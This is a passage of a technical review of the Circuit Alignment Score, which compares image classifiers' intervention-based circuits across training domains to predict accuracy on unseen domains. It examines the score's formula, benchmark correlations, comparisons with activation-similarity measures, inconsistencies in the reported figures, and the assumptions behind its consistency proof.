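This produces one graph per class per domain. (For transformers, the graphs also include attention heads.) A graph kernel, which is a formula for comparing graphs, gives each pair of graphs a similarity between 0 and 1. The default kernel counts the small branching patterns that two graphs share. If S_ij is the similarity between class i's circuit in one domain and class j's circuit in another, and there are c classes, the Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) is:

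CAS = (1/c) · Σ S_ii − (1/(c(c − 1))) · Σ S_ij, where the second sum covers i ≠ j

Take two classes with these made-up similarities:

| | Cartoon dog | Cartoon horse |
|---|---|---|
| Photographed dog | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Photographed horse | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The average similarity is 0.7 within a class and 0.2 between classes, so CAS is 0.5.

CAS can fall because a class's circuit changes between domains, which Banerjee and colleagues call drift, or because the circuits of different classes become alike, which they call entanglement. They argue that a good measure must distinguish the two. The table of similarities shows which has happened, but CAS alone doesn't. If both same-class similarities drop by 0.3, CAS is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If both cross-class similarities rise by 0.3 instead, it is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

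### Results on 48 classifiers

The main test used PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. Banerjee and colleagues combined four network designs, four training methods and three kinds of regularisation to get 48 classifiers. They trained on three domains at a time, averaged CAS over the pairs of training domains and compared the result with accuracy on the fourth domain. The rank correlation between CAS and accuracy was 0.88, averaged over the four choices of test domain.

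Three measures of activation similarity did worse. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists how different the activations are for every pair of images, makes a second list from another recording and correlates the two. SVCCA looks for combinations of units in the two recordings that vary together. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is:

CKA = Σ K_ij·L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

K_ij and L_ij are the similarities between the activations for images i and j in the two recordings, after subtracting the averages from each table of similarities. The rank correlation with accuracy was 0.58 for CKA, 0.23 for SVCCA and 0.14 for RSA.

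This comparison of causal and recorded measures has two flaws. All three activation measures normally compare two networks, or two layers, on the same images. Here the photographs and cartoons are different pictures, so the result depends on how they are paired, which Banerjee and colleagues don't explain. CAS also uses class labels to separate same-class from cross-class similarity, and the activation measures don't.

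A fairer test would apply the CAS formula to activations, comparing each class's average activations across domains. That score would resemble the winning entry in the 2020 competition, which measured how tightly activations cluster by class. Without that test, we can't tell whether CAS does well because it uses interventions or because it uses labels. The poor results for general-purpose similarity measures don't contradict the success of recorded attention in the parenthesis networks, because the researchers there either chose a pattern suited to the task or fitted a predictor to other networks with known outcomes.

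### What the score needs

CAS uses no images from the test domain, because it compares circuits from the training domains with one another. But it does require labelled images of every class in each training domain, and thousands of runs per class, to find those circuits, although Banerjee and colleagues describe it as a prediction from the trained weights alone. With a single training domain there is nothing to compare, and the rank correlation was only about 0.4 to 0.5.

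Anyone with labelled images from the training domains can simply hold some back and measure accuracy on them. This had a rank correlation of 0.73 on PACS, the best of the simple alternatives. With the default kernel, CAS was clearly better, but the margin depends heavily on the choice of kernel:

| Score | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS, default kernel | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
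| CAS, optimal-transport kernel | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| CAS, random-walk kernel | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy on held-out training domains | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Office-Home and DomainNet are larger image collections with 65 and 345 classes. The number of units kept per layer also varied, from 30 on PACS to 164 on DomainNet, and in both cases the chosen number gave the highest correlation with test accuracy. Someone using CAS on a new problem wouldn't have the test accuracies needed to choose it that way. In a practical test on cartoons, a user would have had to try the top five classifiers ranked by CAS to include the best one, compared with the top seven ranked by held-out accuracy.

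Two checks support the score. The first concerns noise, which was a serious problem for circuits in language models. When Banerjee and colleagues found circuits for the same domain from different sets of images, the average dissimilarity was 0.10, compared with 0.50 between domains. The second concerns whether CAS might only have reflected the training method, since classifiers trained with a penalty for treating domains differently had high scores and high accuracy, while those trained in the ordinary way were low on both. On cartoons, the correlation between CAS and accuracy was still at least 0.89 among classifiers trained by the same method.

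Some details need clearing up before anyone relies on the exact figures. Banerjee and colleagues describe testing their classifiers on the held-out domain, but in a footnote they give the repository of DomainBed, a standard benchmark suite, as the source of the true accuracies. If the accuracies came from there, the scores and the accuracies may belong to different training runs. They also describe the activation measures both as calculated from the last hidden layer and as calculated from numerical summaries of the circuits. They report the correlation for sketches as 0.83 in one place and 0.88 in another.

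### What the proof assumes

Banerjee and colleagues call CAS the first provably consistent predictor of its kind. The proof concerns sampling error. Suppose one classifier would have a higher CAS than another if someone could average over every possible domain. With only M domains, the chance of ranking the two wrongly is at most

σ² / (M·m²)

where m is the true difference between their scores and σ is how much that difference varies from domain to domain. If m and σ are both 0.1, three domains guarantee only that the chance of a wrong ranking is at most one in three. The proof also treats the domains as independent random draws, which is hard to apply to photographs, paintings and cartoons that somebody picked.

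To connect CAS to accuracy, they assume that whenever one classifier is more accurate than another across domains, it also has a higher CAS. They acknowledge that they haven't proved this and that it holds only approximately in their experiments. The correlations between CAS and accuracy range from 0.93 on the cartoons in PACS to 0.68 on DomainNet's quick drawings. So more domains are guaranteed to give a more precise CAS ranking, but whether that ranking matches the accuracy ranking is an empirical question.

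They do prove that a classifier with perfect accuracy in every domain must have circuits that are partly shared across domains and distinct between classes. The proof only holds if some images of each class could come from either domain, which is doubtful for photographs and sketches. It also doesn't show that a classifier with such circuits will be accurate in every domain. A classifier that recognises animals by their colour could use the same circuits for photographs, paintings and cartoons, and get a high CAS, but still fail on black-and-white sketches.

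### Networks that agree on every input

Two networks that compute the same function are equally robust, as with the rescaled networks discussed earlier. This weakens one argument for CAS, which is that a measure must "distinguish models that compute the same function via different circuits".

CAS could still give different scores to two networks that behave identically. Suppose one network detects dogs with a single unit, while another has separate units for photographed and drawn dogs whose outputs always add up to the same total. The second network's dog circuit changes between domains, so its CAS would be lower, even though both networks would make exactly the same mistakes. Because CAS is sensitive to the route a network takes to its output, the lower score would wrongly indicate that the second network generalises worse.

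The argument works better for networks that agree only on the training domains. These can behave differently elsewhere, as the parenthesis networks did, and no score based only on their outputs in the training domains could distinguish them. Banerjee and colleagues' proof is really about this case. It shows that such scores cannot detect some internal differences, but it does not show that circuit similarity identifies the network that will generalise better.

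### Other evidence on circuits

All these results for CAS come from the group that proposed it, in a paper from September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to repeat them. The closest independent work is *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which also uses the internal structure of vision transformers to choose models before deployment and monitor them afterwards. Its tests of model choice include PACS and changes of hospital and geographic location. When Banerjee and colleagues ran its two circuit scores on PACS, the rank correlations were 0.89 and 0.98, against 0.91 for CAS on the same type of network. Both scores need unlabelled images from the new domain, and the better one also needs validation data from unfamiliar domains for calibration. *Inside-Out* supports the broader idea that circuits carry information about robustness, but it is not evidence for the specific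 CAS formula.

In *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi study how networks generalise to new combinations of familiar parts. They replace activations to measure how consistently a network's internal values respond when one part of the input changes. They prove that a high score on the training data limits how much worse the network performs on new combinations. As with the bounds based on mutual information, this limit doesn't imply that a network with a low score will do badly.

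How much a circuit appears to change between domains also depends on the method used to find it. Anani and colleagues found circuits for ImageNet classes, then searched for them again using pictures from shifted data sets. The certified circuits generally overlapped more across data sets than the ordinary ones, although the network was the same. Some apparent drift can therefore come from unstable components that the search happened to include, and a ranking based on CAS could change with the search method.
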